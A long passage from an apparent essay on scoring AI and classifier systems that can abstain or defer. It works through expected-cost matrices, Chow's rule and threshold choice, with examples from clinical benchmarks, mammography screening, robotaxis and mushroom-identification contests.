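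Few safety benchmarks go into this much detail. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Of the 210, only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 72 list the risks they leave out. The review didn't count how many specify what happens after an output, but a pass-or-fail rate can't convey that information.

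### The default determines what abstention is worth

Suppose that the factory has no engineer, so the 90 readings that Model B deferred become abstentions. Of these, 20 come from hazardous machines and 70 from safe ones. The factory could let those machines run, a default of "clear", or shut them all down:

| System | Hazardous machines left running | Safe machines stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
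| Model A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B, default "clear" | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Model B, default "shut down" | 2 | 80 | 82 |

Model B's outputs are identical in the last two rows, yet it makes either the fewest mistakes or the most, depending on the default. Switching from the first default to the second stops 20 more hazardous machines but also stops 70 more safe ones. The switch is worthwhile if leaving a hazardous machine running is more than 3.5 times as bad as stopping a safe one.

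The same calculation works for a single reading. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is hazardous, *L* the loss from leaving a hazardous machine running and *S* the loss from stopping a safe one. Then

$$\text{expected loss of abstaining} = \begin{cases} pL & \text{if the default is "clear",}\\ (1-p)S & \text{if the default is "shut down".}\end{cases}$$

If the default action is "clear", the expected loss from abstaining rises as the hazard becomes more likely. If the default is "shut down", it falls. Neither matches the constant loss *c* that much of the theory assigns to abstention. Neither default waits for a person, so each of these 90 abstentions is an automatic decision to clear or shut down.

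Shutting down is also not always safe. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff for a confirmation check, which is a deferral. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that cars defaulted to stopping where they were or pulling over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

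Stopping one car at a dark junction probably does little harm. Stopping many at once does more harm per car because they can block one another, as some robotaxis did, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A benchmark that assigns a fixed penalty to every stop would miss this. The evaluator needs to test withheld cases together when they are likely to arrive together.

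### One "undecided" answer or two

Some benchmarks treat "undecided" as an answer that can be right or wrong. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents audit the records of real, anonymized hospital patients. Each of the 750 cases has one correct verdict out of four options: "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan, judging by blood creatinine. If nobody measured creatinine in those 48 hours, the correct verdict is "lack of data". If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, it is "medically ambiguous", because the usual thresholds don't apply.

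Separating the two kinds of "indeterminate" is useful because they call for different actions. Someone can look for a missing blood test, while an ambiguous case needs a specialist. The benchmark does not score those next steps. An agent gets full credit for the exact verdict and none otherwise, so confusing the two kinds of "indeterminate" loses as much credit as answering "yes" instead of "no".

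Chatrath and colleagues report two error rates for withholding. Over-commitment is the share of indeterminate cases on which the agent gives a definite verdict. Over-abstention is the share of definite cases on which it answers "indeterminate". Across 16 systems, over-commitment ranged from 21.3 to 55.3 percent and over-abstention from 7.3 to 16.5 percent. Four of the systems show how little accuracy reveals about this:

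| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 38.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

The two Gemini models are almost equally accurate, but Gemini 3.6 Flash gives a definite answer for nearly twice the share of indeterminate cases.

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all 16 systems abstain too little, because each has a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention. That conclusion needs some care, since the first rate is a share of indeterminate cases and the second is a share of definite ones. The published percentages fit a split of 150 indeterminate cases and 600 definite ones. On that split, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a definite verdict on 32 cases where it should have abstained, and abstained on 67 that it should have decided.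 Its problem is more that it abstains on the wrong cases than that it seldom abstains. The other systems have this problem too, since their "lack of data" answers were right only 46 to 67 percent of the time.

An agent can notice that evidence is missing and still give a verdict instead of withholding one. In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no sample of it, so nobody could confirm or exclude an infection. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite verdict, with stated confidences of 78 to 100 percent. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, noted in its report that the infection still needed investigating but returned "no", so software that acted on the verdict alone would have missed the warning.

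The text classifier in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) has a single undecided output, "to be decided" (TBD), which it learns from labeled examples just as it learns "yes" and "no". Chandrasekaran scores each class by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the cases in that class and is usually right when it names the class. The average over the three classes was 0.825 on 44,597 test examples, but it fell to 0.495 when Chandrasekaran forced the same outputs into "yes" or "no".

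Four-fifths of that drop occurs because a model that can't answer TBD necessarily scores zero on the TBD class. The rest comes from the other two classes, where F1 fell from about 0.84 to 0.74 because the model now wrongly assigns TBD cases to them. The comparison illustrates well what forced prediction hides, but it isn't evidence that learning a third class beats setting a threshold on a two-class model.

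Chandrasekaran leaves open where a TBD case goes, and this choice affects which mistakes matter. The case might go to a human reviewer, an automated policy check, a request for more evidence or some other cautious fallback. Of the model's 7,758 errors, 1,528 were "no" cases that it marked TBD and 1,143 were TBD cases that it marked "no". If TBD blocks the proposed action by default, these errors, about a third of the total, are harmless because both labels block the action. If TBD goes to a reviewer, "no" cases marked TBD waste the reviewer's time, and TBD cases marked "no" block actions that the reviewer might have approved.

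### Three zones in clinical triage

Clinical triage designs often let the software decide at both ends of the scale and leave the middle to a clinician. In the scheme that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose, a hospital sets two reliability targets. One is a minimum positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. The other is a minimum negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative calls that are correct. The software then searches the scores of past patients for the widest zones that meet the targets. For a cutoff τ at the low end,

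$$\text{NPV}(\tau) = \frac{\text{healthy patients scoring below } \tau}{\text{all patients scoring below } \tau},$$

and the rule-out zone extends up to the highest τ at which this ratio reaches the target. The system clears patients in that zone and escalates patients in the rule-in zone at the top. Everyone in between, in what Kim and colleagues call the gray zone, goes to a clinician.

They tested the scheme on two commercial mammography products with 1,000 screening examinations, 400 of which showed cancer. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a random cancer scores higher than a random healthy case, was 0.928 for the first product and 0.882 for the second. But with a target of 100 percent, which allows no missed cancers, the first product could clear only 167 examinations, while the second could clear 290. A clinic that wants software to clear the easy cases might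 therefore prefer the second product, even though it ranks cases less well.

This reversal is fragile. At 100 percent sensitivity, the cutoff sits just below the lowest-scoring cancer, so one unusual tumor can determine how many examinations a product may clear. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds rest on very few cases. They also set the cutoffs on the same 1,000 examinations they used to count the cleared cases, which guarantees "no missed cancers" in that set but may not prevent them in new examinations.

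A target below 100 percent has a different weakness, which is that it applies only to the zone's average. Suppose none of the 900 patients with the lowest scores have cancer, but 9 of the next 30 do. Clearing all 930 gives an NPV of 99.0 percent, which meets a 99 percent target even though three in ten of the last group have cancer. The evaluator should check the cases near the cutoff separately.

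NPV also depends heavily on how common the disease is. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in a German screening program found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. A null policy that cleared all of those women without examining any images would have an NPV of about 99.4 percent and would meet a 99 percent target. Kim and colleagues simulated lower rates of disease, but they caution that simulation doesn't replace testing in real clinics.

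Cutoffs can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, without affecting care. The new cases differed enough from the older ones that the system's cutoff needed recalibration.

An evaluator also can't work out the clinician's accuracy in the gray zone from overall averages. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models how radiologists' results change when software handles the low-scoring cases, the high-scoring cases or both. Calculations that assumed no correlation between the software's scores and the radiologists' did not match the radiologists' actual readings. An evaluator therefore needs both sets of scores for the same patients.

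### A deployed example: PRAIM

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the German program, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software in the study had a "normal triage" feature, which tagged the least suspicious examinations, somewhat over half of the total, as normal. Its "safety net" feature selected the most suspicious 1.5 percent. If a radiologist had called one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject its suggestion.

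The software made no automatic decisions, because radiologists also read the examinations tagged as normal. The safety net is what the table of actions calls a provisional warning. It comes after the radiologist's own reading, which limits the risk that the radiologist copies the software.

With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The safety net displayed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group, so the warnings may explain most of the increase in cancers found. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings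 also pointed to cancers.

PRAIM was not a randomized trial, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data according to who read each examination and whether the software had tagged it as normal. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The finding on recalls therefore depends on the correction, although several other statistical checks gave similar results.

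Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every examination tagged as normal, with no radiologist reading it. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7 percent. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15 percent lower. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the software group, automatic clearance would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found.

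Those 20 are a minimum, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed appears only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Counting such cases takes two to three years of follow-up. The tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged, nearly twice the rate in the software group. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and radiologists chose which program to use, but it is a reason not to treat a human check of a "normal" tag as fully independent. PRAIM gives good support for adding a warning to human reading, but much less for automatic clearance, which the study never put into practice.

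### What an extra action costs

An evaluator can sometimes add an action without adding a label. Kim and colleagues needed only the true class of each examination, cancer or no cancer, because they could score a deferral by its consequences. CliniCARE-Bench and Chandrasekaran's model also require a label for "undecided", because in both it is the correct answer to some cases. Scoring a request for more data requires the result of the second measurement, and scoring a provisional warning requires a record of how people respond to it.

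Labels for "undecided" are hard to produce reliably. Chatrath and colleagues had three AI models judge every case against written criteria, took the majority verdict and sent the 11 three-way splits to clinicians. On a sample of 70 cases with a majority, a clinician agreed with the result 91 percent of the time, but only 75 percent when one of the three models had dissented. The clinicians saw the models' reports first, so their judgments weren't independent. When two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases, they agreed on 80 percent. Chandrasekaran got labels with much less work, by reusing public collections of sentence pairs and counting the "neutral" ones as TBD. But "neutral" means only that one sentence neither supports nor contradicts the other, and nobody was asked whether a person should review such cases. For example, "the manager approved one new project" doesn't establish that the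 manager approved all of them.

Every action also needs enough test cases. In a 148-case subset of CliniCARE-Bench, only 14 cases were medically ambiguous, so a single case moved the success rate on that class by 7.1 points. When Chatrath and colleagues removed the agents' access to medical guidelines, that rate rose for two systems, fell for two and stayed the same for one, but they could draw no conclusion from only 14 cases.

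For a success rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 26 points with 14 cases and 8 points with 150. A margin of 5 points takes about 385 cases. In the factory, Model B defers 20 hazardous readings in every 1,000, so the evaluator could need more than 19,000 readings to estimate within 5 points how often the engineer recognizes those hazards. If half of the deferrals went to a new "ask for more data" action instead, the number of readings needed would double.

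Extra actions also make systems harder to compare. A test with three actions still works for Model A, which never defers. But a four-verdict test can't fairly score a model with a single "undecided" output, because that output matches neither kind of "indeterminate". The evaluator can publish a second score that merges the two kinds. It's safest to merge only actions with similar consequences. A deferral that defaults to "shut down" should be scored separately from one that defaults to "clear", even though both are called "defer". Settings that each user chooses create a similar problem. Kim and colleagues let each hospital set its own reliability targets, but concede that this complicates comparisons between products and suggest that experts agree on standard values.

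Three actions (act, clear and defer) are enough when every deferred case goes to the same reviewer, with the same deadline and the same default. The model can attach a reason for the reviewer, such as "sensor reading missing", without the benchmark scoring it as a separate action. A fourth action is worth adding when it sends cases somewhere else and the test includes enough of them to measure the difference. In the factory, a second measurement would be worth adding if a technician could often resolve the case without the engineer. A provisional warning makes most sense where a person already looks at every case, as in German breast screening, because someone is always available to respond to it.

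## Pricing the outcomes and computing expected utility

A manager who has to choose between Model A and Model B needs prices as well as counts, because leaving a hazardous machine running does far more harm than stopping a safe one. A utility matrix lists a value for every pairing of action and true class, all in the same unit. Here is one for the factory, written as costs. A false alert costs 1 unit, a missed hazard 20 and a review 0.5, and for now the engineer never makes a mistake:

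| True class | Alert | Clear | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The zeros mark the best action for each class, and the other entries are the extra loss from doing anything else. Stopping a hazardous machine therefore has a zero even if the stop itself causes some loss.

To get a system's expected cost, multiply each price by how often that pairing occurs and add up the results:

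$$\text{expected cost}=\sum_{a}\sum_{y}P(a,y)\,C(a,y).$$

Here *P*(*a*, *y*) is the share of cases that have true class *y* and receive action *a*, and *C*(*a*, *y*) is the price of that pairing. Expected utility is the same quantity with the sign reversed. For 1,000 readings:

| System | Total cost | Cost per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 × 1 + 10 × 20 = 240 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 10 × 1 + 2 × 20 + 90 × 0.5 = 95 | 0.095 |
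| Defer everything | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 0.500 |
| Alert on everything | 900 × 1 = 900 | 0.900 |
| Clear everything | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 2.000 |

Model B costs less than half as much as Model A, although it would score five points lower on a forced-prediction leaderboard. "Clear everything" is the most expensive policy in the table, even though it was more accurate than Model B.

Prices also help the factory choose a default. If it has no engineer, shutting down Model B's 90 undecided machines leads to more mistakes than letting them run, but costs 0.120 per reading instead of 0.450.

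This sum assumes that the cost of one case doesn't depend on the others. The assumption fails when many robotaxis stop at once and block each other, or when a repair crew stops responding after the tenth false alert in a week. The evaluator then has to assign a cost to each group of cases as a whole.

### When a model should answer

The simplest price list has only three entries: *U*<sub>correct</sub>, *U*<sub>wrong</sub> and *U*<sub>abstain</sub>. A model that has a probability *q* of being right should answer when the expected value of answering is higher than the value of abstaining:

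$$q\,U_{\text{correct}}+(1-q)\,U_{\text{wrong}}>U_{\text{abstain}}
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
q>\frac{U_{\text{abstain}}-U_{\text{wrong}}}{U_{\text{correct}}-U_{\text{wrong}}}=p^*.$$

This is Chow's rule, and *p*\* is the break-even confidence. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4 and an abstention scores 0, then *p*\* is 0.8, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8.

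The three rewards affect a ranking only through *p*\*. To see why, subtract *U*<sub>wrong</sub> from all three and divide by *U*<sub>correct</sub> − *U*<sub>wrong</sub>. This shifts and rescales every model's average in the same way, so the order stays the same. A wrong answer is now worth 0, a correct answer 1 and an abstention *p*\*, which gives

$$\text{score}=\text{share correct}+p^*\times\text{share withheld}.$$

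Ravikumar points out that varying *p*\* from 0 to 1 covers every sensible choice of three rewards, and that *p*\* = 0 gives ordinary accuracy. If all errors in the factory were equally bad, Model A would score 0.950 and Model B would score 0.898 + 0.090*p*\*. Model B would score higher if *p*\* was above 0.58, meaning that a deferral was worth more than 58 percent of a correct decision.

In *On the Value of ML Models*, Casati, Noël and Yang (2021) reach the same result by pricing a correct answer at 1, an abstention at 0 and a wrong answer at −ω. The break-even confidence is then ω/(ω + 1), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to 50, 75 and 90 percent. They suggest plotting each model's value against ω. If one model's curve is at least as high as another's wherever the second model's curve is above zero, the first model is at least as valuable in every application that fits these three prices,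 given enough test data.

When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are not instructed to guess on SimpleQA, their curves cross at a penalty of about 0.08. This is o4-mini's lead in right answers divided by its excess of wrong ones, (20.6 − 16.0)/(76.8 − 20.8). o4-mini is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth of the benefit from a right one. Above a penalty of 0.77, which is GPT-5-mini's ratio of right answers to wrong ones, abstaining on every question has a higher expected utility than using either model.

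A developer can apply Chow's rule in two ways. If the model's confidence is calibrated, the formula gives the cut-off directly. Otherwise, the developer can try many cut-offs on a separate set of labeled cases and keep the one that yields the highest value. Casati and colleagues show that recalibrating the scores does not improve the second method if it preserves their order.

A wider spread of confidence adds value. Suppose two calibrated models are both right on 80 percent of cases. The first has 80 percent confidence in every answer, while the second has 100 percent confidence in half its answers and 60 percent in the rest. At a penalty of 4, the first model earns nothing whether it answers or abstains, while the second earns 0.5 per case by answering only when its confidence is 100 percent. At a penalty of 1, both should answer every case, and both earn 0.6 per case.

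Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied a penalty of 4 to three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. The researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three. They asked each system 1,000 factual questions, three times over:

| System | Correct | Withheld | Score at penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
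| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

OpenAI's system overtook Gemini's and ranked first at every penalty from 1 to 9. At the low end, its lead depends on how the researchers scored 18 questions whose answers weren't in the documents. They counted any reply to these as wrong, even a factually correct one. Without that rule, Gemini would have led at a penalty of 1, by about 0.938 to 0.929, and OpenAI would have overtaken it at a penalty of about 1.8. The rule makes sense for a product that customers buy to answer only from their own documents, but not for a general test of knowledge.

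### Alarms with unequal errors

Chow's rule with three rewards treats a false alert and a missed hazard as the same mistake. When they have different prices, the model has to work from the probability *p* that the machine is hazardous. In the factory, the expected costs of the three actions are

$$\text{alert: } (1-p)\times 1,\qquad \text{clear: } p\times 20,\qquad \text{defer: } 0.5.$$

Clearing has a lower expected loss than deferring when 20*p* < 0.5, so the model should clear below *p* = 0.025. Alerting has a lower expected loss than deferring when 1 − *p* < 0.5, so it should alert above *p* = 0.5. In between, it should defer. For a reading with a 10 percent chance of hazard, the expected loss is 0.9 for alerting, 2.0 for clearing and 0.5 for deferring to the engineer.

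Without an engineer, the model should alert when 1 − *p* < 20*p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 0.048). The engineer takes over cases on both sides of this threshold. A reading with *p* = 0.03, which the model would otherwise clear, now gets a review, and so does one with *p* = 0.3, which would otherwise stop the machine.

For any false-alert cost *F*, missed-hazard cost *M* and review cost *r*, the rule is

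$$\text{clear if } p<\frac{r}{M},\qquad \text{alert if } p>1-\frac{r}{F},\qquad \text{defer in between.}$$

There is a zone in between only if *r*/*M* is less than 1 − *r*/*F*, which rearranges to

$$r<\frac{FM}{F+M}.$$

In the factory this limit is 20/21, or about 0.95. A review that costs nearly as much as a false alert can still be worthwhile, but only for readings with *p* close to 0.048. If the reviewer can make mistakes, *r* must also include the expected cost of those mistakes.

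These cut-offs assume calibrated probabilities, but the calibration need not hold over the whole scale. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, observe that a score can support the best decision at a given cut-off even if it is inaccurate elsewhere, provided that cases scored above the cut-off really are riskier than the cut-off and cases scored below it really are safer. With deferral, the evaluator has two cut-offs to check. The lower one is harder to check because hazardous readings are rare there. Of 200 readings that score about 0.025, only five should be hazardous, and chance alone could easily make it two or eight.

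The result also depends on how common hazards are. In the test, a tenth of the readings come from hazardous machines. If the share in the real factory were 1 in 1,000 and both models kept the same error and deferral rates within each class, Model A would cost 0.046 per reading and Model B 0.050, while clearing everything would cost only 0.020. Flores and colleagues correct for such a shift by using Bayes' rule to adjust the probabilities before applying the cut-off. When nobody knows the right share, they also average the score over a range of plausible ones. The correction assumes that hazardous machines produce the same pattern of sensor readings however rare they are.

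### Where the prices come from

Sometimes the costs of errors are already in financial records. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) cites earlier work on card fraud, in which a missed fraud costs the transaction amount and a false alarm costs a fixed sum to investigate. In other cases, the evaluator has to estimate the harm from what happens after the classifier's decision. If one missed hazard in 50 leads to an accident, and an accident is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, then a missed hazard is on average as bad as 1,000/50 = 20 false alerts.

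Tracing the consequences of a classification this far is difficult, as a snake identification contest shows. In *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues set a cost of 5 for calling a venomous snake harmless and 2 for the reverse. They assumed, for simplicity, that a single antivenom works on every bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person. In reality there are hundreds of antivenoms, and an unnecessary dose can cause a severe allergic reaction or even death. They state that the costs are illustrative. Realistic costs would depend on the species, the patient, the price and side effects of the antivenom, and whatever else follows the identification.

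Asking people for a ratio is often easier than asking them for a harm estimate. A manager who would stop 20 safe machines to avoid missing one hazardous machine has set *M*/*F* at 20. Existing practice can also reveal the ratio. Guidelines recommend tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, for women whose risk is above a certain level. A doctor who prescribes it at a risk of 1.66 percent accepts treating about 59 women who would not have developed cancer for each woman who would. At 3 percent, the ratio is about 32 to 1.

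Both figures are in use, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025). The lower is a historical standard and the higher comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force, while other researchers use 2 percent. When experts disagree like this, Flores and colleagues ask them for two limits instead of a single number. The lower limit is the risk below which the harms of treatment outweigh any realistic benefit. The upper limit is the risk at which no patient would insist on more certainty before acting.

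The evaluator can then publish the results across the whole range. In the factory, with a review cost of 0.5, the expected cost per reading depends on the price of a missed hazard as follows:

| Cost of a missed hazard | Model A | Model B | Alert on everything | Defer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.240 | 0.095 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
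| 100 | 1.040 | 0.255 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Model A is better than Model B only if a missed hazard is less than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alert. Two managers who disagree over whether the ratio is 5 or 100 can therefore still agree to buy Model B. At a ratio of 100, Model A is worse than stopping every machine. However, the table compares the models as their developers configured them, and a developer who knew the ratio was 100 would set Model A to alert at a lower predicted probability of a hazard.

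The cost of a review should be varied too. With a missed hazard costing 20 units, Model B is cheaper than Model A until a review costs 2.1. But once a review costs more than 0.78, the factory would do better to shut down the machines Model B defers on than to review them. Of the 90 readings it defers, 70 are safe, so alerting on all of them would cost 70 units, or 0.78 each.

### Poisonous mushrooms and the price of "unknown"

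FungiCLEF, a contest in identifying mushrooms from photographs, has a poison metric that weights mistakes by what a forager could lose. Calling a poisonous species edible carries a penalty of 100, calling an edible one poisonous carries a penalty of 1, and any other answer carries none. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues note in *FungiTastic*, a larger mushroom benchmark with the same penalties, that eating a poisonous species can be fatal, while throwing away an edible one "at worst means an empty basket".

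With these prices, a model should call a mushroom poisonous whenever the probability that it is poisonous is above 1/101, or just under 1 percent. Tan, Li and colleagues, in *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi*, found almost the same cut-off by experiment. As they lowered it from 0.2 to 0.01, their system's poison cost fell from 0.258 to 0.123 per observation. They reported no results for cut-offs below 0.01.

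The contest also includes species missing from the training data, for which the correct answer is "unknown". Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer explain in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification* that the poison metric treats this answer as "edible". So "unknown" incurs a penalty of 100 for a known poisonous species and none for a known edible one. Most foragers, however, would presumably leave an unidentified mushroom alone.

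This scoring changed how the teams built their systems. When Tan and colleagues let their system answer "unknown", its classification error fell from 43.1 to 36.5 percent, but its poison cost rose from 0.323 to 0.483. Wolf and colleagues, whose system won in 2024, had it answer "unknown" when entropy exceeded a threshold. Entropy is 0 when a model is certain and rises as it spreads its probability over more species. The threshold was 2.5 if the leading species was edible and 7 if it was poisonous. With 1,604 species and natural logarithms, the highest possible entropy is about 7.4, so the system would almost never answer "unknown" for a mushroom that looked poisonous.

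The poison metric also counts species missing from the training data as edible, so mistaking a deadly new species for a familiar edible one adds no loss. A better matrix would set the loss for "unknown" according to what the forager does next. If the forager throws the mushroom away, the loss should be 0 for a poisonous species and 1 for an edible one, the same as for answering "poisonous". If an expert examines it instead, the loss should be the cost of that examination for both.

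The 2023 contest had a separate metric for biologists who want to find new species, and it gave "unknown" its own penalty. The penalty was 10 for missing a new species, 1 for confusing two known species, and 0.1 for calling a known species "unknown". A program that always answered "unknown" would have scored at most 0.1 per observation. Picek, Šulc and colleagues' *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* reports a best score of 1.9 among the four teams.

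The reason is that once the chance that a species is new exceeds about 1 percent, naming any known species has a higher expected penalty than answering "unknown", and roughly 30 percent of the observations in the validation and public test data were of new species. When the competitor jack-etheredge asked about the metric in *Weighting of metrics and inclusion of balanced/macro accuracy*, an organizer replied that they had removed it because it was "poorly designed and allowed a very simple solution". Calculating the expected penalty of each null policy beforehand would have exposed the problem. The same check is useful for the poison metric, on which calling every mushroom poisonous gives a penalty of at most 1. One 2024 entry, from a team that had trouble submitting its system, did worse than that, with a penalty of 1.604.

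The official 2024 ranking added the poison cost to the ordinary classification error. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* reports that three different teams came first on classification error, poison cost and their sum. The winner on the sum can depend on the chosen prices. In the results that Wolf and colleagues published, their winning system had a classification error of 0.311 and a poison cost of 0.090, for a total of 0.401. The runner-up had 0.244 and 0.163, for a total of 0.407. If the two poison prices had been 80 and 0.8 instead of 100 and 1, the runner-up would have won by 0.374 to 0.383. The overview lists a lower total of 0.362 for the winner, so the real margin was probably wider.

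A single penalty of 100 also covers very different harms, because FungiTastic labels all non-edible species as poisonous. Users can define their own penalties, according to the benchmark's documentation on the Bohemian Visual Recognition Alliance's *Cost-sensitive Classification* page. The contest's 2025 edition concentrated on rare species and instead ranked teams by how often the correct species was among their top five guesses, according to the Alliance's *FungiCLEF 2025 Benchmark*.

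### Scoring over a range of thresholds

An evaluator can average results over many possible costs instead of publishing a result for each. In the *Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues argue that this is the right way to score most classifiers with two actions, because people rarely know the exact costs when they choose a model. With two actions, a single number *c* between 0 and 1 can describe both costs. A false alert costs *c*, a missed hazard costs 1 − *c*, and the best cut-off for a calibrated score is *c*.

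The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, turns out to be such an average. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a hazardous machine and 0 for a safe one. Take a reading with a score of *s*. If the machine is hazardous, the system misses it at every cut-off above *s*. If the machine is safe, the system raises a false alert at every cut-off up to *s*. Averaging the cost over all cut-offs gives

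$$\int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}\quad\text{(hazardous)},\qquad \int_0^s c\,dc=\frac{s^2}{2}\quad\text{(safe)}.$$

If every value of *c* is equally likely, the average cost is half the squared error, so a model with a lower Brier score has a lower average cost. Log loss averages the same costs but gives more weight to values of *c* near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

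Some medical statisticians object that nobody needs the whole range. A doctor might order a biopsy at a cancer risk of 5 or 20 percent but would hardly wait for 90 percent. They prefer decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit at each plausible cut-off *t*:

$$\text{net benefit}(t)=\text{share of true alerts}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\text{share of false alerts}.$$

Flores and colleagues accept the objection but still take an average, only over values of *c* between *a* and *b*. They move every score outside that interval to the nearer endpoint, calculate the Brier score, and subtract the Brier score a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average cost over the interval.

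They tested this on breast cancer data, using the disputed range for tamoxifen of 1.66 to 3 percent. One of their four models, tuned for a 2 percent cut-off, had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the disputed range it had the best score, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. This is a single dataset, but it shows that averaging over irrelevant cut-offs can give the worst score to the model that doctors should choose. It is also a reason to look beyond accuracy. More than half of the relevant papers at two major 2024 conferences used accuracy, though that share is approximate because a language model did the counting.

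The argument covers only two actions. With a third, deferral, the evaluator needs to know the cost of a review as well as the ratio of the costs of the two errors. In the factory, the only cut-off without deferral is 0.048. With deferral, the model clears readings that score below 0.025, passes those between 0.025 and 0.5 to the engineer, and raises an alert for those above 0.5. Averaging over a range around 0.048, such as 0.03 to 0.07, would leave out both of the cut-offs that the factory uses.

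For a system that can defer, it is better to calculate the expected cost of all three actions over a grid of missed-hazard and review prices. This also works for systems that output only an action, which have no Brier score. The Brier score is still a useful separate check on the probabilities. Ravikumar proposes reporting it for the cases a model answers, but warns against comparing models that answer different shares, because a model that answers only easy cases will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

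### Costs that vary from case to case

A failing boiler next to a canteen is more dangerous than a failing pump in an empty yard, and a single price for missed hazards ignores the difference. Setting separate prices also changes the cut-offs. If a review is priced at 0.5 and a missed boiler fault at 200, the classifier should clear the boiler automatically only when the probability of a fault is below 0.0025. For a missed pump fault priced at 2, the limit is 0.25.

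Kang and Mussmann propose a score for such situations, which they call normalized excess cost. If misclassifying case *i* costs *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

$$\text{normalized excess cost}=\frac{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over the misclassified cases}}{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over all cases}}.$$

When all the costs are equal, this is the ordinary error rate. It is mainly meant for tasks with no natural costs, where the cost of an error is based on how clear-cut the case is. If several people have labeled a case, the cost is the absolute value of log((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)). A 10–0 vote gives 2.40 and a 6–4 vote gives 0.34, so an error on the unanimous case counts about seven times as much. For high blood pressure, the cost is the distance between the patient's reading and the diagnostic threshold of 130. For photographs of plants, it comes from a language model's rating of how clearly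 each plant is wild or cultivated.

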